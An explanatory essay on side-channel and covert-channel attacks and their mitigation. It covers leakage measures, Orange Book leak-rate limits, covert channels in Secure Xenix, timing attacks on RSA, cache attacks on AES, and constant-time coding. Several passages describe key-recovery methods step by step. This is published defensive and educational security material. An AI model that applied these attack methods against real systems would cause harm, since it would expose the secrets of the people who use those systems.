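# Whether side-channel attacks can be eliminated, and what it means to mitigate them instead

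## What a side channel is and what it would mean to eliminate one

In computer security, a side channel is a way to learn a secret from how a system behaves rather than from its intended output. For example, a program may take longer to reject some passwords than others, or a chip may draw slightly more current when it handles certain data. Any such behavior that an attacker can measure is called an observable. Observables include time, power, radio emissions, the size of network packets, and the order of a program's operations.

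Engineers who find such a leak can try to eliminate it, so that what an attacker can observe no longer depends on the secret. Or they can mitigate it, leaving it in place but making it slower, harder to reach or less rewarding to exploit.

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* distinguishes side channels, which leak by accident, from covert channels, in which somebody arranges the leak. The physical mechanism can be identical. The term "covert channel" goes back to Butler Lampson in 1973. In *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer (1975) described an experiment on a machine whose users shared a library of programs. One program, supposedly unable to communicate with anyone, read from an agreed page of the library to send a one and left the page alone to send a zero. A second program then timed its own read of that page. If the read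 took microseconds, the page was already in memory, so the bit was a one. The pair transmitted about one bit per second. An attack on a password check, also in Saltzer's collection, likewise relied on detecting whether a page was in memory, but it needed no cooperating sender.

### A password check that stops early

A password of eight lowercase letters has 26⁸ possible values, about 209 billion. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right or wrong may have to try them all.

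Now suppose the program compares the guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It still outputs only "right" or "wrong", but a guess with the right first letter takes at least two comparisons instead of one. So the attacker tries each letter in the first position until one guess takes slightly longer, keeps that letter, and moves to the second position. This takes at most 26 tries for each of eight positions, or 208 in all.

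The check in Saltzer's account worked this way, but the attacker timed a page read, which was much easier to measure than the comparison itself. The machine kept memory in pages and moved idle pages out to slower storage. The attacker placed the guess across a page boundary, with its first letter at the end of one page and the rest on the next, and waited for the machine to move both pages out. After the check failed, the attacker timed a read from the second page. If the read took microseconds, the check had already brought that page back into memory, so the first letter was right. If it took milliseconds, the check had never reached the page, so the letter was wrong. Saltzer disguised some of the systems in the collection, but Openwall, a security project, lists a letter-by-letter leak in TENEX, an early time-sharing system, that paging made worse.

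Programmers still make this mistake. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve language models. vLLM took longer to check an API key (the password that a client program sends) when more of its characters were correct. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's page on the flaw, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

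Whether a repair works depends on what the attacker can observe. If a server held every reply until a fixed moment, someone timing replies over the network would learn nothing from them. The attack in Saltzer's story would still have worked, because it never timed the reply. A repair therefore has to be judged against a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can observe and do. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) give a threat model two purposes, to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope. They think the second is unavoidable, since nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

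### Measuring a leak

Call the secret S and the observation O. The entropy H(S) is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret beforehand, in bits. For eight random letters it is 8 × log₂ 26, or about 37.6 bits. H(S|O) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attacker has seen O. The leak is the difference between them, which information theorists call mutual information:

I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O)

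*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes leakage as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. *Did we learn from LLC Side Channel Attacks?* (2017) applies this measure to cryptographic software and sets out the two extremes. The leak is all of H(S) if the observation completely determines the secret, and zero if the two are independent. Zero leakage also implies independence, so any dependence, however faint, counts as a leak.

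A reply of "wrong" to the first guess at the password reveals almost nothing, since nearly every guess is wrong. The answer carries about 0.0000000002 bits on average. If the attacker can also see how many letters matched before the check stopped, the same guess yields about a quarter of a bit, more than a billion times as much. A login check has to accept or refuse, so it leaks the smaller amount by design. Eliminating the side channel means removing any leak beyond that.

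But the average number of bits leaked can badly misstate the danger. Geoffrey Smith objected that mutual information does not bound the chance of an attacker guessing the secret correctly in one try. Two programs that each hold a random 64-bit secret show the problem. The first always reveals the last nine bits, which leaves the attacker one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest. The second reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second program leaks less on average, about 8.2 bits compared with 9, but the attacker learns the whole secret one time in eight.

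*A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) therefore argues for a worst-case measure, maximal leakage. It notes that maximal leakage can be arbitrarily many times larger than mutual information, and than capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any choice of inputs to a channel can produce. The paper leaves open whether maximal leakage is too cautious in practice or the other two measures are too low. This matters a good deal for mitigation, where someone has to decide how much leakage is tolerable, but much less for elimination, because mutual information is zero exactly when maximal leakage is zero.

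"No leak" can also be defined without probabilities. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) treats a computer as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output the second group sees. This property is called noninterference. Applied to a secret, it means that changing the secret changes nothing the attacker can observe.

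Noninterference is a stricter test than zero mutual information. Jonathan Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, proved that noninterference implies zero mutual information if the users' inputs are independent of one another, but that the converse is false. His example is a machine with a single bit of state and three users, X, Y and Z, who can only flip it. Y looks at the bit to work out whether X flipped it an odd or an even number of times. If Z stays idle, Y learns one full bit per look. If Z's flips are equally likely to be odd or even in number, and Y knows nothing about them, then Y is equally likely to see 0 or 1 whatever X does, and the leak is zero. X still interferes with Y by the 1982 definition, which in effect allows for an attacker who knows or controls what Z does.

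That caution seems justified, because the protection depends on Z being almost perfectly random. By Millen's formula, if Z's flips come out odd 40 percent of the time, the channel has a capacity of about 0.03 bits per look.

### Why noise does not close a channel

In Millen's machine, Z's flips are noise, and they close the channel completely when a flip is as likely as not. A random delay would not do the same for the password check, because it affects right and wrong letters alike and leaves the difference between their average times unchanged.

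Say a correct letter adds d to the average time, and single measurements scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s. The average of n independent measurements scatters less, by s/√n. To see the difference, the attacker has to bring s/√n down to about the size of d, which takes

n ≈ (s/d)²

measurements, times a constant that depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. Ten times the noise therefore costs about a hundred times the measurements.

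For example, if a correct letter adds 10 nanoseconds and the noise is 1 microsecond, each guess needs around 10,000 measurements, so 208 guesses need about 2 million. With ten times as much noise, the total rises to about 208 million, which is still a thousand times fewer than the 209 billion guesses needed to try every password.

Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* works through the same trade-off for cryptographic software. If an attacker can break a system with 1,000 measurements when its timing varies by 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number needed to about 10 million. Kocher thought this was probably more than most attackers could gather, but not an adequate margin by the usual standards of cryptography. The defense also adds an average delay of several seconds to every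 operation. The same scaling applies to other observables. For power consumption, the patent *Differential power analysis method and apparatus* estimates that an attacker needs roughly 90,000 times as many observations if the signal is 300 times weaker or the noise 300 times stronger, but that the attack can generally still succeed.

Adding noise favours the defender, because the defender's delays grow in proportion to the noise while the attacker's work grows with its square. But the attacker's work remains finite for any finite amount of noise.

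### Three claims that "eliminated" can make

An engineer who says that a leak is gone may mean that nothing leaks through the observables in some model. This is a mathematical claim that a proof can settle. The standard example is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a fresh random bit. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) state that the encrypted text gives an attacker no information about the message other than its length, so the leak is zero if the model excludes length. Goguen and Meseguer also stated the limits of their model. They assumed that a single output function captures everything the system gives its users, and they wrote "we do not attempt to describe that" about whatever users might learn by other routes.

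The claim that nothing leaks from the real device is much stronger, because nobody has a complete list of what a physical machine reveals. In *Side Channels*, Anderson recalls a school computer in 1972, an IBM 1401, that made a nearby radio whistle in a tone that varied with the data. A fix for one observable signal often leaves another. Kocher warned that even if a timer holds back each result until a fixed moment, the machine's power consumption or responsiveness may still change detectably when the computation finishes. Testing can show that a device leaks, but a test that finds no leak shows only that certain instruments detected nothing over a certain number of measurements.

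The remaining claim is that no attack is worth making, even if the device leaks freely. Starting in the 1960s, NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding against stray radio signals. After the Cold War, by Anderson's account, people began to realise that usually nobody had been listening. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the United States used this kind of eavesdropping mainly against United Nations missions in New York, and only against the few countries whose computers it couldn't get into with malware. A judgement that no attack is worth making can be sound, but it can go out of date even if the equipment stays the same, because it depends on what attackers want, what their tools cost and what easier routes they have. It also depends on the size of the secret. A leak of one bit per second is too slow for stealing a film, but it would reveal the eight-letter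 password in under forty seconds.

Only the claim about a model is elimination in the strict sense: every observable in a stated threat model is independent of the secret.

### The levers of mitigation

When engineers can't eliminate a side channel, they have five main ways to mitigate it. Most of these either raise the number of measurements an attacker needs or reduce the number the attacker can get, so the averaging rule explains why they work.

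- They can weaken the signal, which shrinks d. Shielding does this. So did a cheaper method that Anderson and Markus Kuhn developed for the bulky monitors of the time. They found that most of the revealing radio energy sat at the top of the spectrum, and filtered the top 30 percent out of the shapes of the letters. Users could hardly see the change on the screen, but the emitted signal dropped dramatically.
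- They can add noise, which raises s. Some shared computers had randomised system clocks for this purpose. Anderson's verdict on limiting covert channels is that some capacity almost always remains.
- They can limit observations, which caps n. A cash machine that keeps the card after a few wrong PINs is the familiar case. The limit can leak as well: on some smartcards the current rises sharply as the card prepares to record a wrong guess, and an attacker who sees the rise may be able to reset the card before it does so.
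- They can move the secret away from the attacker. Governments now grade equipment by the distance at which an eavesdropper could exploit its emissions. Ordinary commercial machines usually fall in the grade that is safe from 120 metres. Offices keep their most sensitive data on the equipment furthest from the perimeter and shield only what they must, which costs far less than shielding everything.
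- They can shorten the secret's useful life, so that it changes before the attacker has enough measurements to average. Since version 4.1, the EMV standard for bank cards has required a fresh key to authenticate each transaction, which the card derives by encrypting a counter under a master key. No two of the encrypted values that leave the card share a key. The master key itself stays the same and does some work in every transaction, so that step still needs protection of its own.

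## Covert channels in shared military computers and the first accepted leak rates

Anyone who leaves a leak in place has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. The US military faced this decision early, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives two examples from around 1970. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but wanted to handle its few secret missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used. At the Pentagon, the Air Force wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

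Such a machine can leak secrets even if it checks who opens which file. An analyst may run a program that contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that works for whoever planted it and has the same access to files as the analyst. The operating system can stop the Trojan horse from copying secret data into a less secret file, but the Trojan horse can still signal the data, bit by bit, to a program that an uncleared person is running on the same machine.

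### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the problem in commercial terms. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program someone else owns, and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to that owner. Lampson pointed out that a customer who gets wrong answers at least has evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace.

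Some of his examples are obvious, such as a service that writes the data into its owner's files. Three are less so.

The owner of the service has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits per bill, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

The file lock works because many systems, as a safety measure, refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens an agreed file for reading to send a one and leaves it closed to send a zero. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing, which fails if the bit is a one. Two more files serve as clocks. The service uses one to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses the other to confirm that it has read the bit, so neither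 program has to measure time. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write.

The last example uses the load on the system. A service can send a message by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program can receive it by measuring how fast the machine responds. Other users' work adds noise to this channel, but Lampson observed that a suitable code would still get the message through.

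He proposed four rules for confining a program:

- Total isolation: a confined program calls no other program. This is enough to stop leaks if the program also keeps no memory between runs, but it is impractical, because it rules out calls to the operating system. Even a program that makes no deliberate calls takes turns on the processor and has its memory moved to and from disk.
- Transitivity: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the confinement extends to that program too. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it.
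- Masking: the customer determines everything that the service feeds into the bill, the system load and similar paths. For the bill, this works like a purchase order. The customer calculates the price from a published specification, and the service can refuse the job. (Chip designers use "masking" for something else, splitting a secret into random shares.)
- Enforcement: the operating system holds the service to what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down or by adding pointless disk accesses.

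Applying masking and enforcement to every path would eliminate the leak, but the operating system would need a complete list of paths. Lampson doubted that anyone could produce one: "There is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". He treated his own list as complete only for the sake of argument. He also warned that enforcement might demand a lot of resources, and suggested bounding the capacity of the channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

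### Why designers settled for less than elimination

Both of Lampson's worries turned out to be justified. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental secure operating system at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Millen had just proved that the system obeyed the standard mathematical model of military secrecy. The designer then explained how a secret program could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but it didn't rule out this channel because the model didn't include the disk quota.

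In a 1975 comment on Lampson's paper, Lipner thought that designers could close the file-like paths and the bill with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the system-load channel seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. According to Multicians, a website on the history of the Multics time-sharing system, closing that channel on Multics would have meant hiding how much processor time secret programs needed. The scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for them and leave the machine idle whenever they didn't use them.

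Schaefer, who helped shape the military's criteria, argues more generally in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that every system handling several levels of secrecy needed some internal programs to divide up shared resources. A Trojan horse could always use these programs to signal, even if they worked exactly as specified. Schaefer gives this as one reason specialists stopped calling such systems "secure" and started calling them "trusted".

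### The three numbers in the Orange Book

The US Department of Defense (1985) set out how to evaluate such systems in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Lampson had used "covert channel" only for paths like the system load, but the Orange Book used it for both storage and timing channels. In a storage channel, such as the file lock, one program writes something that another can read. In a timing channel, such as the system load, one program changes how quickly the system responds to another.

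The Orange Book has a short guideline on how fast a channel can be before it matters. It gives three rates, each with its own reason:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a commonly used device normally put it out.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Every such system had slow channels deep in its design, and slowing them further could cost a great deal and degrade the service for legitimate users.
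- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible. Auditing means recording the relevant events in a log. This need not slow the machine down, and it gives administrators a way to detect a serious leak and respond to it.

None of these reasons concerns the size or value of the secret. The highest figure comes from the speed of terminals (Millen identifies them as ASR-33 teletypes), and the other two from what was practical for designers. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the official guide that the National Computer Security Center later published, with Virgil Gligor as its main author, acknowledges that the two lower limits were "not justified based on any specific policy".

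Millen says that these rates were only ever guidelines, and the text of the Orange Book supports this. It says that some systems may be unable to remove every channel above 1 bit per second and still perform acceptably. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, nevertheless wrote that systems from class B2 upwards had to avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second. The Orange Book did require a thorough search for storage channels at class B2, and an estimate of the maximum rate of each. Class B3 added timing channels, and A1, the highest class, added formal methods of analysis.

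To keep the estimates pessimistic, evaluators had to assume that only the sender and receiver were using the machine, even though other programs could cut the rate by up to about 75 percent. But the procedure was lenient in that evaluators did not have to consider channels in combination under either the requirements or the guideline. A system could have ten channels of 0.9 bits per second, each rated acceptable, and a Trojan horse able to use all ten at once could leak 9 bits per second.

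### Eliminating, slowing and auditing

Gligor's guide describes three ways to handle a channel once someone has found it.

The designer can eliminate a covert channel by ensuring that sender and receiver share nothing or by removing the feature that carries the signal. Lampson's bill is one of the easier cases, because the system can give everyone the same fixed allowance or keep separate accounts for each level of secrecy. Other resources are harder to divide without waste. If each level gets a fixed share of memory, some of it goes unused. Programs on different processors can also signal by competing for access to memory. To prevent this, the system can run programs at the same time only if they have the same level, which in the worst case leaves all but one processor idle.

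Some covert channels stay open because closing them would break existing programs. On Unix-like systems that support levels of secrecy, a secret directory can sit inside a less secret one. Unix does not delete a directory that still contains files, so a program at the lower level can test whether the secret directory is empty by trying to delete it. A secret program can therefore send bits by adding and removing a file. Multics did not have this channel, because it would delete a directory along with its contents. Unix could have done the same, but programs already relied on the deletion failing.

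The designer can also slow the channel down with noise or delays. Unix, for example, numbered new processes (running programs) in order. A receiver could start two processes and check whether their numbers were consecutive. If they weren't, the sender had started one in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Assigning the numbers at random made the rate negligible and had almost no drawbacks. Delays are more of a nuisance, so designers mostly put them where ordinary users would seldom notice. Many channels, for instance, work by having the sender fill up a table so that the receiver gets an error message. Such errors are rare in normal use, so designers can delay the message to slow the channel with little effect on other users.

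Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the fear of getting caught. Gligor lists several weaknesses. Ordinary operations, such as opening a file, carry the signal, so an investigator may be unable to tell from the log who is a spy and who is an innocent user, or which party sent and which received. The investigator usually can't tell what leaked either, because the sender can encrypt it first. Some timing channels are impractical to audit. The Orange Book also required only that a system be able to audit storage channels, not that anyone turn the auditing on.

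### Two channels in Secure Xenix

Gligor works through two channels in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, using times from an IBM PS/2 computer. The simple formula for the rate is

B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time the sender takes to set a bit, and Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next one. Tcs is the time the machine takes to switch from one program to the other, which it does twice per bit. On this computer, a switch took 3 milliseconds.

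The inode table lists the files in use and has limited space. The sender signals a bit by filling the table or leaving room, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2. The sender has to act only when a bit differs from the one before, which is half the time if zeros and ones are equally common, so Ts averages 3.05 milliseconds. The receiver always tries to open a file and has to close it again half the time, so Tr averages 12.1 milliseconds. The total is 12.1 + 3.05 + 6 = 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second.

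The other channel uses the secret directory that Unix will not delete. Adding or removing a file takes the sender 30 or 22 milliseconds, so Ts averages 13. The receiver's attempt to delete the directory takes 3,020 milliseconds if it fails, or 180 if it succeeds, plus 260 to create the directory again. Tr is therefore 1,730 milliseconds, the total is 1,749, and the rate is about 0.57 bits per second. The guide does not explain why a failed deletion takes 3 seconds, but a deliberate delay before the error message would explain it.

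The directory channel is acceptable under the Orange Book's guideline but should be auditable. The inode channel is less than half as fast as a teletype but still leaks data at 47 times the acceptable rate.

The formula assumes that the sender uses zeros and ones equally often. In the directory channel, a zero takes about half a second and a one about three seconds, so a sender can leak data faster by encoding the message so that only about one bit in five is a one. Millen's method finds a channel's capacity, which is its maximum rate. Gligor's guide gives the result for this channel as 0.512 bits per second, but that must be an error, since the maximum can't be lower than the 0.57 achieved with equal use. The guide's own solution to the equations gives about 0.74.

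The difference matters more once a designer adds delays. According to the simple formula, a delay of about 1.96 seconds after each failed attempt to open a file would reduce the inode channel to 1 bit per second. But only a 1 causes a failure, so a 0 still takes about 18 milliseconds. The sender can send long runs of 0s and encode the message in the positions of the occasional 1s. By Millen's method, the capacity is still about 2.5 bits per second.

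### What leaks at one bit per second

The table shows how long four secrets of different sizes would take to leak at the Orange Book's three rates. The page of text has 2,000 characters of 8 bits each, and the satellite image, an example from Gligor, has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits each.

| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 0.6 seconds | 1 min 4 s | 10 min 40 s |
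| 256-bit key | 2.6 seconds | 4 min 16 s | 42 min 40 s |
| Page of text | 2 min 40 s | 4 h 27 min | 44 h 27 min |
| Satellite image | 5 h 50 min | 24 days | 243 days |

Encryption keys are the worst case, because a key is short and may unlock a whole collection of classified files. Even at the Orange Book's threshold for auditing, a 256-bit key would leak in under 45 minutes.

Gligor argued that the limit should depend on what the machine is used for. In one of the guide's examples, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of farm crops and has a covert channel that can leak 10,000 bits per second. A spy could get at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the total, which Gligor considered negligible. In another, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, one five-millionth of the rate in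 the first example, so that a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

Auditing, like the rate limit, works best for large secrets. Gligor thought that administrators who checked the logs afterwards would very probably notice a channel that ran for hours to steal images, but might well miss one that ran for eleven minutes to steal a key. Auditing can still help if someone notices the theft of a key in time, because an administrator can replace the key, whereas a stolen document can't be made secret again. But the new key doesn't protect messages that the spy recorded under the old one.

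Proctor and Neumann objected to the idea of an acceptable leak rate. They found it hard to believe that many security officers cared about how quickly data leaked rather than whether it leaked. Their example is a channel that carries about one bit every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question can have the sender repeat the answer, and will be 99 percent sure of it after about five hours.

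They accepted some exceptions. A slow channel is tolerable if the data stops being secret before it can get out, as with some battlefield information. It may also be tolerable if one can put a price on the data and show that stealing it would cost more, although they thought it foolish to price national security secrets. If every user is cleared for everything on the machine, covert channels add no risk. These tests are reasonable, and unlike the Orange Book's three numbers, they depend on the secret and the people using the machine.

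Proctor and Neumann also denied that covert channels were inevitable. Separate, unconnected computers for each level of secrecy have no covert channels between them, but staff then have to carry data from one computer to another by hand. They proposed a compromise in which each processor would handle only one level, and the levels would share only specially designed disks and network equipment. Millen mentions a proposal of theirs for a shared disk server with no covert channels, and says nobody built it.

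The damage done by the tolerated channels is hard to estimate. Millen writes that the question of whether anyone had exploited a covert channel was so sensitive that it went unanswered for years. Then Bob Morris, former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered "Yes" at a workshop. Millen later told MIRI, a research institute in California, that Morris would say nothing more.

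### What became of the limits

The 1993 guide kept the Orange Book's two limits, a lower one for auditing and an upper one for action, but no longer fixed their values. The National Computer Security Center left those to the accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use at a particular site, since they would know what data it held and who would use it. The Center also advised manufacturers to make the delays adjustable so that each site could set its own. According to Lipner, the government and computer companies invested a great deal in evaluations under the Orange Book, but in the end largely abandoned both the criteria and the security model behind them.

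## Timing attacks on cryptographic software and constant-time code

Limits on leak rates do little to protect encryption keys, and programmers of cryptographic software have mostly tried to eliminate the leaks instead. They write constant-time code, which is meant to keep secrets from influencing anything that affects how long a program takes. The rules for writing it grew out of a series of attacks that began in 1996.

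### Kocher's attack on modular exponentiation

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two of the oldest public-key systems, use the secret key x as an exponent. The computer calculates yˣ mod n, the remainder after dividing yˣ by n. An attacker knows n and can see y, which may be an encrypted message, but doesn't know x.

A simple program for computing yˣ mod n starts with a running value of 1 and goes through the bits of x from left to right. It multiplies the running value by y if the bit is 1 and skips this multiplication if the bit is 0. Either way, it squares the running value before moving to the next bit. It reduces every result mod n to keep the numbers small. For x = 13, or 1101 in binary, the running value after each multiply-or-skip step is y, y³, y⁶ and then y¹³.

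An attacker can use the total time to estimate how many bits of x are 1. Kocher showed that the attacker can recover every bit, because some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others and the attacker can work out which numbers the program is multiplying.

Suppose the attacker has recorded the total times for a few hundred messages and already knows the first few bits of x. For each message, the attacker repeats the known steps to get the running value, then works out how long the next step would take if the next bit were 0 and if it were 1. Only the prediction for the correct bit describes a step the program actually ran, and that step's time is part of the recorded total.

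To tell the two guesses apart, the attacker subtracts each set of predicted times from the totals and checks how much the results vary from message to message. If a single step has variance v, subtracting the correct times lowers the variance by v, because that step no longer contributes to it, while subtracting unrelated times raises it by v. The variances for the two guesses therefore differ by 2v, and the attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance. The attacker then reuses the same recordings for the next bit. After a wrong guess, all the later running values are wrong and no guess lowers the variance, so the attacker knows to go back.

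Kocher tested the timing attack on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, using a 120 MHz Pentium. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds, and a whole exponentiation took about 0.42 seconds. With 250 timings, the variance test identified the correct guess in 88.5 percent of 2,450 comparisons. Accuracy improves as the attack proceeds, because fewer unknown steps remain to add noise.

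Kocher pointed out that the timing leak remains even if the software does the multiplication every time and throws away the result when the bit is 0. The squaring that follows also takes a variable time, and the number it squares still depends on the bit.

### An RSA key recovered over a network

For some years, engineers generally thought that timing attacks threatened smartcards and similar devices, but that the other work on a busy server would hide the timing differences. Brumley and Boneh tested this assumption in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003) on OpenSSL, the cryptographic library that many web servers used.

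An RSA key contains two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. OpenSSL did its calculations separately mod p and mod q, which is up to four times faster than working mod N. This defeats Kocher's original attack, because someone who doesn't know p and q can't work out the intermediate values. But it makes the running time depend on p and q, and anyone who learns one of them can compute the private key.

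After a multiplication mod q, OpenSSL sometimes had to subtract q once more to bring the result into range. If the attacker sends a number g to decrypt, the chance of this extra subtraction is (g mod q)/2R, where R is a fixed power of two. The chance rises as g approaches q and falls almost to zero once g passes it, so this effect makes the decryption time drop sharply at q. A second effect makes decryption slower just above q. OpenSSL had a faster way to multiply numbers of equal length, but could seldom use it there because g mod q was short. Brumley and Boneh found that one effect dominated for about the first 32 bits of q and the other for most of the rest. The attack uses only the size of the change in decryption time at q, so it works whichever effect dominates.

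The attacker finds q by binary search. Once the attacker knows the first few bits of q, they make one number from those bits followed by zeros, and a second that is the same except that the next bit is 1. If that bit of q is also 1, both numbers lie below q and processing them takes about the same time. If it is 0, q lies between them and the times differ.

To get a clear signal, Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring values for each of the two numbers, seven times each. They needed only the first 256 of q's 512 bits, because a known algorithm can calculate the rest. The attack recovered a 1024-bit key in about two hours, using 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries. It also worked against an Apache web server half a mile away, across three routers.

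They found that timing tests were a poor guide to safety. Adding six no-op instructions to their test program reversed the direction of the time difference for one bit. Compiling OpenSSL without optimisations cut the number of queries the attack needed to under 359,000. A library could therefore pass a timing test and then become vulnerable after a small patch.

### Blinding

Brumley and Boneh recommended blinding, a defence Kocher had proposed in 1996. Before decrypting the ciphertext g, the server picks a random number r and computes rᵉg mod N, where e is the public exponent. It then raises this to the secret exponent d. Since (rᵉ)ᵈ = r mod N, the result is r times the message, and the server divides by r to recover the message.

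With blinding, decryption still takes a variable time, but the attacker no longer knows which number the server is working on and so can't predict that time. Blinding slows decryption by 2 to 10 percent. OpenSSL already offered it as an option, but Apache's encryption module left it off. OpenSSL turned it on by default from version 0.9.7b, and the attack stopped working.

Blinding is strictly a mitigation. Kocher noted that the average time still reveals how many bits of the exponent are 1, and that blinding "does not provably prevent timing attacks". Brumley and Boneh nevertheless preferred blinding to making every decryption take the same steps, which they thought would be harder to maintain. They worried, for example, that a compiler might remove a dummy subtraction because nothing used its result.

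### Cache attacks on AES

Blinding relies on the arithmetic of RSA, so it does not carry over directly to AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Fast AES programs look up precomputed results in tables of 256 entries. In the first round, the position in the table is a byte of the message XORed with a byte of the key. (XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.) Anyone who knows the message and learns which entry the program read can therefore work out the key byte.

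Some timing attacks exploit the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds, compared with 50 to 150 for main memory, and all the programs on the processor share its space. In the attack that *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) found most effective, the attacker fills the cache with their own data, triggers an encryption, and then times how long that data takes to read back. A slow read means that the encryption pushed that piece of data out of the cache.

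Caches typically move data in blocks of 64 bytes, or 16 table entries, so the first round reveals only four of the eight bits in each key byte, and the attacker gets the other four from later rounds. Tromer and colleagues recovered the key to an encrypted Linux disk using 800 writes to the disk, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. The attacking program needed permission to write to a file on the disk, but no special privileges. In another version of the attack, the researchers obtained key bits without knowing either the message or the encrypted text.

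Even the total time of an encryption can be enough to recover an AES key. Bernstein (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, describes using timings to find 105 bits of a 128-bit key and then searching the remaining 2²³ (about eight million) possibilities. This method is simpler but much less sensitive. Tromer and colleagues ran Bernstein's code against the encrypted disk for ten hours without getting a signal.

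A program can also calculate AES without tables, which prevents these attacks but is slower. Tromer and colleagues observe that the speed of the version with tables was a major reason AES won the competition to become the standard.

### The rules of constant-time code

These attacks led to three rules:

- No branch may depend on a secret.
- No memory address may depend on a secret.
- No instruction whose duration varies with its inputs may work on a secret.

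The usual constant-time policy forbids branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets. It leaves out a third rule, against passing secrets to instructions whose running time depends on their operands. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rule depends on the hardware, since an instruction can take a fixed time on one processor and a variable time on another. Adjonyo and colleagues also call "constant-time" a misnomer, because the running time may vary, but only with public information such as the length of a message.

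Here is a branch that breaks the first rule by choosing between x and y according to a secret bit:

```
if (bit) result = x;
else     result = y;
```

A programmer can replace it with arithmetic:

```
mask   = -bit;
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Computers represent −1 as a row of ones, so the mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The operation `&` keeps only the bits of a number where the mask has a one, `~` flips the mask, and `|` combines the two results. Say x is 1100 and y is 1010. If the secret bit is 1, the mask is 1111 and the result is 1100 | 0000 = 1100. If it is 0, the mask is 0000 and the result is 0000 | 1010 = 1010. The program performs the same operations in both cases.

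The same technique works for table lookups. The program reads every entry and uses masks to keep the one it needs. A password check can XOR each pair of characters, combine all the differences with `|`, and test the result only at the end.

Code that only partly follows these rules has proved vulnerable. In *CacheBleed*, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger recovered 2048-bit and 4096-bit RSA keys from a version of OpenSSL designed to resist cache attacks. They used bank conflicts in an Intel processor's cache to distinguish between addresses in the same block, and needed to observe 16,000 operations.

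### What a proof of constant time covers

Programmers can check code against the constant-time rules with verification tools, but these tools need an exact definition of what the attacker sees. In the usual definition, the attacker sees a list of every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses, but not how long the program runs. The code passes if any two secrets produce the same list for the same public input. This condition is a form of noninterference.

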